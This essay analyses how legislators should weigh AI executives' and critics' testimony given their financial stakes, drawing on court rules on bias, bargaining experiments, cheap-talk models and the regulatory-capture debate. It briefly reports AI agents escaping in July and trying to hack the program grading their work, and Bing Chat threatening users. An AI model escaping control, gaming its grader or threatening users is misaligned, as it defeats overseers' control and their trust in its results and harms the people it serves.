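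Bob can also object to Wilma whichever side she takes. If she says that acid rain is serious, he can ask why she works for a coal company. AI executives are in the same position. When Amodei says that AI is dangerous, critics ask why he builds it or accuse him of advertising. If he said it was safe, they would point to his shares. Each reply may be fair, but a critic who would dismiss him either way has stopped using what he says as evidence. Nor can his warning and his reassurance both count as evidence against the danger. If reassurance from a witness should lower our estimate of the danger, a warning from the same witness must raise it.

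A stake matters most when the listener has to take the speaker's word for something. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, argues that a vested interest gives listeners good reason to doubt premises they accept only on the speaker's say-so. The interest has no bearing on whether those premises, if true, support the conclusion. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* similarly treats doubts about a person's say-so as a response to a statement, not to an argument.

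Amodei's forecast about biological weapons relied on a study that he only outlined to senators, so his interests mattered a good deal. Dally of Nvidia argued that limits on AI would fail because anyone can send software anywhere, and a senator could assess that argument without trusting him. Senators could still use his stake as a hint about what he might have left out. The chips that Nvidia sells have to travel by ship or plane, which makes them easier to control than software.

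### How courts treat motives

Lawyers in American courts may question witnesses about bias and bring in other evidence to prove it. The leading case is *United States v. Abel* (1984), about a bank robbery. One of the robbers, Kurt Ehle, pleaded guilty and testified against John Abel. The defence called Robert Mills, who said Ehle had told him in prison of a plan to implicate Abel falsely. The prosecution then recalled Ehle, who testified that all three men belonged to a secret prison gang whose members had to lie for each other. An appeals court threw out Abel's conviction, partly because it held that membership of a group proves nothing about a person's truthfulness.

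The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It defined bias as a relationship that might lead a witness to slant testimony "unconsciously or otherwise", and listed self-interest among its causes. It held that evidence of bias is almost always relevant, because it gives a jury reason to think the testimony less likely to be true. The prosecution did not have to prove that Mills accepted the gang's rules, since the only penalty he faced was that the jury might not believe him. By the same reasoning, a senator can ask about an executive's shares without evidence that they have affected the executive's judgement.

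The Court also considered how strong the bias was likely to be. It said that if Mills and Abel had both belonged to the Book of the Month Club, the jury would probably have inferred no bias. The trial judge had also kept out the gang's name, the Aryan Brotherhood, in case it prejudiced the jury against Abel. Committees have no judge to exclude such details, so a senator can give a billion-dollar shareholding and one speaking fee equal emphasis, although only the shareholding gives a witness much reason to mislead.

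Courts also give credit to a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker's own interests and is therefore harder to attribute to the speaker's stake. Hearsay, a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that it is true, is normally inadmissible. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as printed by Congress, makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they "believed it to be true". The rule also requires corroboration in some criminal cases. Congressional committees don't have to follow the rule, and their witnesses usually testify in person, but the same reasoning applies to hearings.

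The U.S. Supreme Court limited this credit in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rented car. He admitted transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson. Harris later refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the prosecution used what he had told an investigator. The Court decided that each remark had to be against Harris's interest in its own right. His admission did not make his accusation against Williamson more credible, because "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Four justices would have excluded everything Harris said, because he had been caught with the cocaine and had little to lose by admitting his part, while blaming someone else could have earned him a shorter sentence.

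By the same test, crediting Amodei's 2023 sentence about a "substantial slowdown" is no reason to credit his claim, in the same document, that working at the frontier helps Anthropic make AI safer. The four justices' point applies to companies that report their own accidents. If a victim is about to publish the details anyway, the company loses little by confessing first and may look conscientious.

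A speaker gives up little by calling for strict rules that Congress is unlikely to pass, but some people more clearly sacrifice something to give a warning, such as a job or shares.

### Lies and self-serving beliefs

A witness with a stake may lie, or may sincerely believe whatever serves their interests. An experiment on lawsuits showed that sincere people can be badly biased. Critics of AI companies often overlook this and assume the witness is lying, and defenders overlook it too when they reply that the witness is obviously sincere.

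Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other to be the defendant. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned money or marks for a close guess. The award was $30,560. In the 26 pairs who received no other instructions, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants.

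Lying probably doesn't explain this gap, because the students were rewarded for guessing accurately. Their roles were also assigned at random, so they hadn't picked a side based on what they already believed. In AI, by contrast, many people join a safety-minded laboratory or a campaign group because they already believe that AI is dangerous, so a match between their jobs and their beliefs doesn't prove that the jobs produced the beliefs. But the experiment shows that a role can produce beliefs in less than an hour, even when there is a small reward for accuracy.

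The study was small, with 49 pairs. But *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes similar biases in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. It attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively.

If sincere witnesses gave false warnings as often as liars did, their warnings would deserve the same weight. Marcus said that Altman's fears were obviously sincere. If so, Altman was not lying, but his belief could still have been self-serving. A liar might deny a clear test result, while a sincere witness who evaluates information selectively is more likely to go wrong where the evidence is ambiguous. A regulator who trusts an executive's honesty should therefore discount the executive's forecasts more heavily than the measurements the executive reports.

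Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. In earlier research that Babcock and colleagues cite, people who learned about it expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. In the 1997 experiment, the other 23 pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they guessed. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. So a senator might learn more by asking an executive or a campaigner for the best evidence against their own view than by asking whether their interests had affected that view.

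### Colleagues who share a stake

When several people give the same warning, a listener can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the witnesses are independent, meaning that if we already know whether the warning is true, one person giving it doesn't make another more likely to give it.

Suppose that ten employees of one company all have the interest toward alarm shown in the table, so that each warning has a ratio of 1.5. If the warnings were independent, together they would have a ratio of about 58 and would raise the regulator's estimate from 10% to about 86%. But if all ten employees own the same shares, have seen the same test results and talk to each other, the last nine may just repeat what the first one says. In the extreme case, those nine warnings add nothing, and the estimate stays at 14%, where the first warning put it. Real colleagues fall somewhere between these extremes,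 and it is very hard to say where.

The open letter that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 was stronger evidence than one employee's word, because the signatories came from rival companies and had seen different models. But they worked in one small industry, and people often sign such letters because their friends have, so they were not 1,134 independent witnesses. The letter also doesn't show how many employees disagreed. Ten people from one campaign group who agree about extinction, or ten people from one chip company who agree that export controls will fail, are not ten independent witnesses either.

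In a milder case, Bengio and Russell had both signed the call for a pause, so their agreement in July 2023 was somewhat weaker evidence for senators than agreement between two unconnected witnesses would have been.

### When talk is cheap

The probabilities in the table were assumptions about how witnesses behave. Game theory can derive that behaviour from what a witness wants. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied cheap talk, meaning messages that take no money or effort to send and that the listener cannot check. In their model, an informed expert sends a message to a decision-maker, whose action then affects them both.

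In the simplest version, the danger is a number from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely beforehand. The expert knows the number, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants the level of restriction to equal the danger, while the expert wants it higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and the one it wants. If *b* is 0.05 and the danger is 0.40, the regulator wants a level of 0.40 and the expert wants 0.45.

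Precise, honest reporting cannot last in this case. An expert who wants the regulator to believe 0.45 would report 0.45 if the regulator believed every report, but 0.50 if the regulator learned to subtract 0.05. Any fixed correction encourages the expert to exaggerate more, which is another reason not to apply a standard discount to a witness's number.

The expert can still convey something by being vaguer. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the expert divides the scale into intervals and in effect reveals only which one contains the danger. The regulator responds with the midpoint of that interval. If the danger is exactly at a boundary, the expert must be indifferent between reporting the interval above and the one below, because otherwise the expert would misreport dangers close to the boundary. The level the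 expert wants there, the boundary plus *b*, must therefore be equally far from both midpoints. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*.

If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, the number of distinguishable messages can be no higher than the largest *N* for which

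2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the expert can send three.

| Message | Danger lies between | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

The strongest warning from an expert with an interest in raising alarm is therefore the vaguest message, covering more than half of the scale, while "low" covers about an eighth. The pattern reverses for an expert with an equal interest in reassuring people. The most reassuring message then covers everything from 0 to 0.533, and the strongest warning covers only dangers above 0.867.

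A small increase in bias greatly reduces how much the expert can communicate. The expert can send at most seven distinct messages if *b* is 0.01, but only two if it is 0.1. From 0.25 upward there is only one, so the regulator learns nothing. Even less may get through, because there is always an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the expert and the expert has no reason to say anything meaningful. Lecture slides from Columbia University call this "babbling" and describe the model as a formal version of the idea that communication depends on how well the two sides' preferences align.

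The model assumes that the regulator knows exactly how biased the expert is and that the expert knows exactly how large the danger is. In a real hearing, senators and AI executives lack that exact knowledge. The model also leaves out perjury law and reputation, as well as a second expert or a document the regulator could check, either of which can let the regulator learn more. It therefore fits best when nobody can test the claim for years, as with the probability of human extinction. The one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman signed in 2023 gave no probability or mechanism. The model predicts this sort of vagueness in warnings of great danger, although a short sentence is also easier for hundreds of people to agree on.

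### Errors in applying the discount

The likelihoods are judgements, and the estimate is sensitive to them. In the worked example, a warning from the witness with an interest in raising alarm gave an estimate of 14% because this witness would warn 60% of the time if there were no danger. If the true figure is 30%, the estimate should be 25%, and if it is 80%, about 11%. There is no good way to measure this rate for extinction risk, because nobody has a record of past cases in which an executive warned of extinction and turned out to be right or wrong. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, model listeners who have to judge a source and the truth at the same time. In their model, listeners can do this rationally only if they start with some knowledge in common with the source. For AI, the best substitute is a witness's record on nearer claims that are easier to check, such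 as Amodei's forecast of when models would give serious help with biological weapons.

Evidence on how well people make these adjustments is mixed. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how language models handle persuasion, cites 2025 research suggesting that a Bayesian model best describes how people weigh an adviser's motives. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) found a serious failure to adjust in an experiment where people sent messages about political questions. Senders with an incentive to be rated truthful by the receivers told more falsehoods than senders without one, mainly when the truth did not suit the receiver's party, but receivers rated both groups as about equally truthful. This is worrying for hearings, because a witness who wants to be believed can do well by agreeing with the members who invited them.

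Listeners also trust messages they like. In one kind of test, people give a guess that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then tells them that the true answer is higher or lower than their guess. People know that the source either always tells the truth or always lies, but not which. Since they considered both answers equally likely, the message should not change their view of whether the source is honest. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) models people who prefer one answer by adding a term to Bayes' rule that favours the more attractive belief. A listener with this bias concludes that a source with welcome news is probably honest. Thaler used a version of the test and found the bias among the people who received the messages.

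Nearly every witness has some stake, so a legislator can find a reason to discount any unwelcome statement. One who dislikes regulation can decide that everyone who warns about AI benefits from alarm, and one who fears AI can decide that everyone who offers reassurance has been paid to. Both can then keep the view they started with while believing they have weighed the evidence carefully.

Some suspicion of unwelcome news is rational. Olsson, a philosopher at Lund University, and co-authors have studied what happens when people judge a source's reliability by the content of its message. The regulator in the worked example did this, raising the probability that the witness had an interest in causing alarm from 50% to 79% after hearing the warning. A listener who had initially put the chance of danger at 1% would have raised the probability of such an interest to 85%, and one who had put it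 at 50% would have raised that probability only to about 63%. So two reasonable people can hear the same warning and come to disagree about the witness as well as the danger.

But the regulator's estimate of 21% already includes this extra suspicion. Lowering it further because the witness is probably biased would count the same stake twice. It is safer to write down before the hearing how likely each witness is to warn of the danger if it is real and if it is not, and to change those numbers after the testimony only if the hearing reveals a new fact about the stake.

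## Whether extinction warnings serve regulatory capture

Critics usually discount an AI company's warning on the grounds that the company wants rules that would protect it from competition, and that frightened officials are more likely to write them. Investors, computer scientists, a White House adviser and columnists on the left and right have made this argument since 2023. Some think the executives are making the danger up, while others think the executives believe their own warnings but still ask for the wrong rules, a criticism that is much harder to answer.

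### The accusation from 2023 to 2026

Three weeks after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the best-known early version of the regulatory capture charge, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen (2023) accused chief executives of wanting "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reported that he repeated the charge on a podcast and that his firm declined to say which companies he meant.

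That autumn Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team who had once taught Altman, made the charge about extinction warnings in particular. He said large technology companies were creating fear because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported the quarrel that followed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng but was gentler about motives, telling Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow AI pioneer, that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, said large companies were using the fear to promote their products.

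In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) traced the dispute to an essay in which Jack Clark of Anthropic said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

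In June 2026 Amodei asked for compulsory federal testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse him again of locking in Anthropic's lead or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. They did, and by September they could also cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's fear was genuine but wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), also pointed to the coming sale.

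The critics distrusted the companies but agreed on little else. LaChance (2026) reported in *Mollie Hemingway* that the journalist saw a plan for censorship after Trump leaves office that would "keep anybody else out for decades to come". On the left, Noah (2026) wrote in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump was foolish to reject regulation, but he did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

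### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen borrowed his theory from Bruce Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission when he published it in 1983. Yandle had worked in government and noticed that many businesses wanted regulation, though economists often assumed they resisted it. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) quotes him as saying that industry and labour want regulators to provide "protection from competition, from technological change", and from losses.

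His example was the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to shut for a day each week. The Baptists argued for the law in public, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, and the bootleggers profited without ever having to meet the Baptists.

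The bootleggers and Baptists theory explains how a rule gets enough support to pass. It leaves open whether drinking is harmful, and Andreessen accepted that the same holds for AI. He wrote that the Baptists can be right and still give cover to the bootleggers, and that it is not enough to impugn people's motives, though he then did so at some length. Which moral argument works also depends on who is in power. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a former regulatory official's review of the theory, finds the pattern everywhere, but with winning arguments that vary greatly between administrations. Safety was a winning argument in the Senate in 2023. The need to beat China has done better in Washington under Trump, and companies that want fewer rules can use that argument as cover too.

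One person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Andreessen had in mind people who receive salaries or grants to warn about AI. He also suspected the people who build it of wanting credit for its importance, and quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." An executive who fears AI and owns shares in an AI company is a simpler case. Finding out who sold the whisky would separate Yandle's two groups, but no such check works on Amodei, who could sincerely fear extinction and still prefer whichever rule suits Anthropic. His requests are informative when fear and profit would lead him to ask for different rules.

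### Five claims in one accusation

Congress has created no licensing system for AI, so by Carpenter and Moss's test most critics are describing attempted rather than actual capture. These critics also conflate at least five accounts of what the companies hope to gain, each of which implies different behaviour.

| What the company wants | What it would do | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
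| Barriers to new competitors | Ask for rules with high fixed costs; avoid liability that grows with sales | Support for exemptions, publicly funded tests or strict liability |
| Limits on open-weight models | Ask for limits on publishing models, whatever safety tests find | Acceptance that an open model may go free if it passes the test closed models face |
| An antitrust exemption | Slow down only by agreement with rivals, on terms they set | Slowing down alone; support for outside enforcement and for letting newcomers catch up |
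| Advertisement | Stress the product's power, hide its defects, and warn most before raising money | Publishing failures that put customers off |
| Distraction | Bring up extinction when officials ask about present harms | Raising present harms unprompted and supporting rules on them |

The first claim comes from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keep newcomers out. Erickson's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years. Later economists, notably Steven Salop and David Scheffman, showed that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs by more.

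Suppose a safety audit costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with sales of $20 billion pays 0.1% of its sales, while a start-up with sales of $40 million pays half of its sales and probably closes. If the lost competition lets the large company raise its prices by 0.2% without losing customers, it earns an extra $40 million, twice the cost of the audit. Under product liability, by contrast, if claims for damage come to 1% of sales, the large company pays $200 million and the start-up $400,000. Erickson therefore thought it telling that Amodei's September essay asked for audits and did not mention product liability. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a lawsuit that a big company would survive could bankrupt a start-up.

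There is also evidence against this claim. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier, and Altman told senators much the same in 2023. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) raises the concern that a ten-person start-up could not afford to comply, but an exemption for small developers would protect that start-up. It would do less for a well-funded challenger about to cross the threshold, which is the company the leaders have most reason to fear. A regulator judging whether a rule is a barrier therefore has to consider the cost of becoming a frontier developer as well as the cost of being a small one.

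The second claim concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A free substitute limits what other companies can charge. Erickson put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a company selling access to a closed model offers a lead of only about four months over the free alternative. A rule could remove that alternative without mentioning open models. If every developer had to watch for misuse and be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a company that runs its models on its own servers could comply, but one that had published its weights could not.

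Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that open-source AI was going down a dangerous path, and the *Examiner* quotes a French technologist who took this as a plea to ban the competition. But nobody can recall published weights, so a person who cared only about safety would also want stricter checks before publication. Because commercial interest and concern for safety would both lead to the same request, the request is weak evidence of either motive. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government be able to block any frontier model that fails independent tests, including Anthropic's. That is better evidence of good faith, although a test can still favour closed models if closed-model companies choose what it measures. Ng's phrase "large tech companies" was too broad, since Meta, on whose board Andreessen sat, was publishing open models.

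The newest claim concerns antitrust law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier developer admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some of the co-ordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

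AI companies that agree to pause face a real legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Promises, notices to the other companies and penalties for cheating would make the pause work, but they would also prove that an agreement existed. Safety might not be a defence. The Supreme Court rejected that argument from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would endanger the public.

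A hypothetical example shows why outsiders find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. Suppose two companies each earn 2 if both race, because training costs consume most of their revenue, and 5 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it earns 0 and the other earns 6. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so they can earn 5 each only through an agreement that both can enforce. An executive who wanted to save money and one who was terrified of AI would therefore both say that they would slow down if their rivals did.

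Felstead's preferred solution is a statute. If the law required developers to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. He opposes a general exemption. By November Amodei had moved in this direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI systems, and described steps Anthropic had taken alone, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Both facts are weak evidence against the cartel claim. Six weeks is a modest sacrifice, and a statutory speed limit could preserve the leader's position more reliably than a private agreement, since the government would punish anyone who broke it. In his first essay, Amodei said openly that pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

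Amodei's timing is open to the same doubt. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI then, and Karpf thinks it is winning now, which would mean that Amodei began to campaign for a slower race when his company had a lead to protect. However, he had already accepted in his written testimony of 2023 that a slowdown might be necessary.

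The claim that warnings are advertisements could be true even if no government ever regulated AI. Investors and customers cannot easily measure how powerful a model is, so an insider's warning that it might destroy the world may persuade them that it is capable enough to handle their accounts. But the September essay also discusses the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, including their attempt to hack the program grading their work, and Amodei added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. Disclosing such incidents is poor advertising to a bank choosing software. Erickson himself relayed a report that Anthropic's share filing would list public backlash against AI as a risk to the business.

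Investors may react differently from customers. Karpf notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, and investors who believe that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous may find that figure more plausible. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei could have stopped issuing warnings then if their only purpose had been to sell the shares, but he published his second essay at the end of the month. This is weak evidence that the warnings had another purpose, because executives of a newly listed company still care about the share price.

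The argument that extinction warnings distract legislators assumes only that legislators have limited time. Rules about a future superintelligence cost a company nothing this year, whereas rules about surveillance or data centres would apply to what it already does. Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, complained that the warnings distract from military uses of AI, and ABC News listed environmental damage, hacking incidents and mass surveillance among the other uncomfortable subjects. The hearings do not fit this claim very well. When Altman was asked for his biggest nightmare in 2023, he talked about jobs. Amodei's main evidence in 2026 was a hacking incident that had already happened. Shoker could still be right about the effect on newspapers and committees, whatever the executives intended.

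A critic cannot consistently make all five claims about the same warning. Barriers to entry and limits on open models require officials to act, whereas a warning works best as a distraction if officials do nothing about AI at all. It works as advertising in either case.

### The replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He has worked on forecasts with Kokotajlo's group, so he has a published position to defend. He gives three arguments.

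The first is that experts with no company to protect are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. He also cites Bengio and Hinton. Hinton had told Ng that he left Google to speak freely about the threat. Some former employees gave up money. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably forfeiting more.

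This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear of extinction, but it is not evidence for the rules they propose. Bengio and Russell agreed with Amodei about the danger in 2023 but asked for stricter measures than he did, and Coxon called for a pause.

Alexander's second argument is that the executives were worried about AI before they founded their AI companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about extinction from AI. The record of it runs to 62 pages. If Amodei's concern was a deception, he would have had to plan it eight years before he founded Anthropic. Altman wrote a blog post about the threat to humanity in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. His case is weaker because he was already investing in technology companies and helped to start OpenAI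 within the year.

Critics tend to miss that some of this early record also concerns the remedy. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped companies could learn to co-operate. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. So Amodei did not think up co-ordinated slowing for the share sale of 2026, though he might have noticed by then that his old idea had become profitable.

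The third argument is that the plot would be "incredibly dumb". By the autumn of 2026, considerable evidence supported this. Sanders had presented a bill to ban superintelligence, and Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China. But senators had welcomed the same warnings in 2023, and companies adopt foolish plans fairly often. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that executives were still plotting in late 2026 than against the claim that some were plotting in 2023.

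In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. He reasoned that if the fear served their interests, they should have been spreading it. Almost all of them dismissed the danger or avoided the subject, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Elon Musk was the exception. Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei had become more cheerful in public as their companies grew. By 2026, however, both were warning of the danger again.

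His evidence refutes the claim that "Big Tech" as a whole is behind the warnings. It is less useful against a claim about OpenAI and Anthropic alone, because companies have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and would lose from almost any limit on AI, and Meta gave its models away. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to a few closed models and might gain from the right kind of limit. The companies raising the alarm were the ones that could profit from it, but an equally good and more innocent explanation is that people who took the danger seriously were more likely to found a company devoted to advanced AI.

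None of these replies addresses Karpf's objection, because he concedes at the start that Amodei is sincere. He argues that every proposal in the September essay happens to benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares the outside evaluators he proposes to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. Evaluators who earned a fifth of what the employees around them earned would soon apply for jobs at the company. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei also calls on governments in the essay to require evaluators at the other frontier companies. But Karpf's doubts about pay and independence would apply even if the danger were as great as Amodei believes.

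Sincerity also does not protect anyone from the self-serving bias that Babcock and colleagues found. An executive who has feared AI since 2013 can compare the possible rules honestly and still conclude that the best is the one his company already follows.

### Separating the danger from the remedy

An executive who tells a committee that AI could kill everyone and that large models should therefore be licensed is making two claims, and a conflict of interest may distort only one of them. Altman believed in the danger before OpenAI existed, but his licensing plan suited the company in 2023. Conversely, a company might exaggerate the risk of extinction to get attention, yet propose tests that would be worth having anyway because they would catch more ordinary faults.

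A regulator can keep the two apart with a simple calculation. A rule is worth adopting if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *r* is the share of it that the rule would remove, *H* is the harm, and *C* is the cost of the rule, including lost competition. An interest toward alarm distorts what a witness says about *p*. An interest in a particular rule distorts what the witness says about *r* and *C*, even if the witness is scrupulous about *p*.

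Suppose the harm is 1,000 units and the regulator puts *p* at 10%, so the expected harm is 100 units. Licensing would remove 20% of that and cost 15, for a net benefit of 20 − 15 = 5. Audits combined with strict liability would remove 15% and cost 5, for a net benefit of 15 − 5 = 10. A regulator who accepted everything the company said about the danger should still reject its licensing plan.

The separation is not complete, because the best rule can depend on how great the danger is. With these numbers, licensing becomes the better choice once *p* passes 20%. A company that wants licensing therefore has a reason to exaggerate a danger it sincerely believes in, and a company that would rather have no rules has a reason to understate it. But estimating *r* and *C* requires much less trust in the witness than estimating *p*, because the text of a proposed rule is public, and economists and rival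 companies can work out whom it would hurt. A senator can also ask the executive to suppose that Congress has ruled out the company's own plan, and to say which of the remaining rules, including the ones that would cost the company most, would reduce the danger most.

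## Interests that favour reassurance

Andreessen, Sacks and LeCun have all accused AI companies of frightening officials for profit, and all three stood to lose if officials became alarmed. A witness who says that little is wrong is usually asking officials to leave the rules as they are, which can be worth a great deal of money. Interests that favour reassurance get less attention than those that favour alarm, perhaps because a reassuring witness does not seem to be asking for anything.

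### What calm officials are worth

Suppose a safety rule would cost a company $1 billion a year, and investors value the company at 20 times its annual profit. The rule would take about $20 billion off the company's value, and an executive who owned 1% of the shares would lose $200 million. Even delaying the rule would save the company $1 billion a year. Reassurance also helps with sales, because a bank or a hospital will sign a contract sooner if regulators seem relaxed about the product.

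Fear of lawsuits affects what a company writes down. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly warn companies against recording dangers in emails and memos, because an opposing lawyer could show them to a jury. An executive whose staff follow this advice can truthfully tell a committee that no document describes a problem. Casper and colleagues also describe Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers learned little from the episode.

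Governments can have the same interest. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials who fear that a rival country will dominate AI remove safeguards because they believe winning will make their own country secure. People who believe this can acknowledge the danger and still argue that restraint would be worse, or impossible. Leach found that industry witnesses at the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 frequently described AI development as unavoidable. Altman, for example, contrasted giving people time to adapt to the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, but left out the option of not building it.

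### The people who reassure, and their stakes

When LeCun testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023, he introduced himself as Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, so the senators knew who paid him. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he said that even the most powerful AI systems were far from human intelligence and had limited ability to reason. He praised the voluntary safety commitments that companies had made to the White House, and argued for publishing basic models so that anyone could test and improve them. Meta had released its Llama 2 model for free two months earlier, so limits on open models would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI or Anthropic. The official transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records him telling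 Senator Jon Ossoff that openness was his personal view "and also Meta's policy".

Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer's safety team could really judge if a model was safe to release. LeCun replied that Meta had allowed only approved researchers to download the first Llama model, and that testers had spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 produce dangerous content. He said that open language models had existed for three years and the harm "has not materialized so far". He did not mention that somebody had leaked the first Llama model online about a week after its release, which made the vetting largely pointless. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about the leak in June, so LeCun may have assumed that the senators knew, but having a stake in the outcome makes this kind of omission more likely. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, later asked whether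 the public should trust vendors alone to weigh the risks and benefits.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagreed with LeCun about open technology, the issue that mattered most to Meta. He accepted that it spreads innovation but doubted that it was the best way to reduce the harm from powerful models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can set rules for its use, he said, and OpenAI's rules kept out Chinese developers. Ding also told the senators not to overestimate China's AI, which weakened the argument that America had to forgo safeguards to compete with China.

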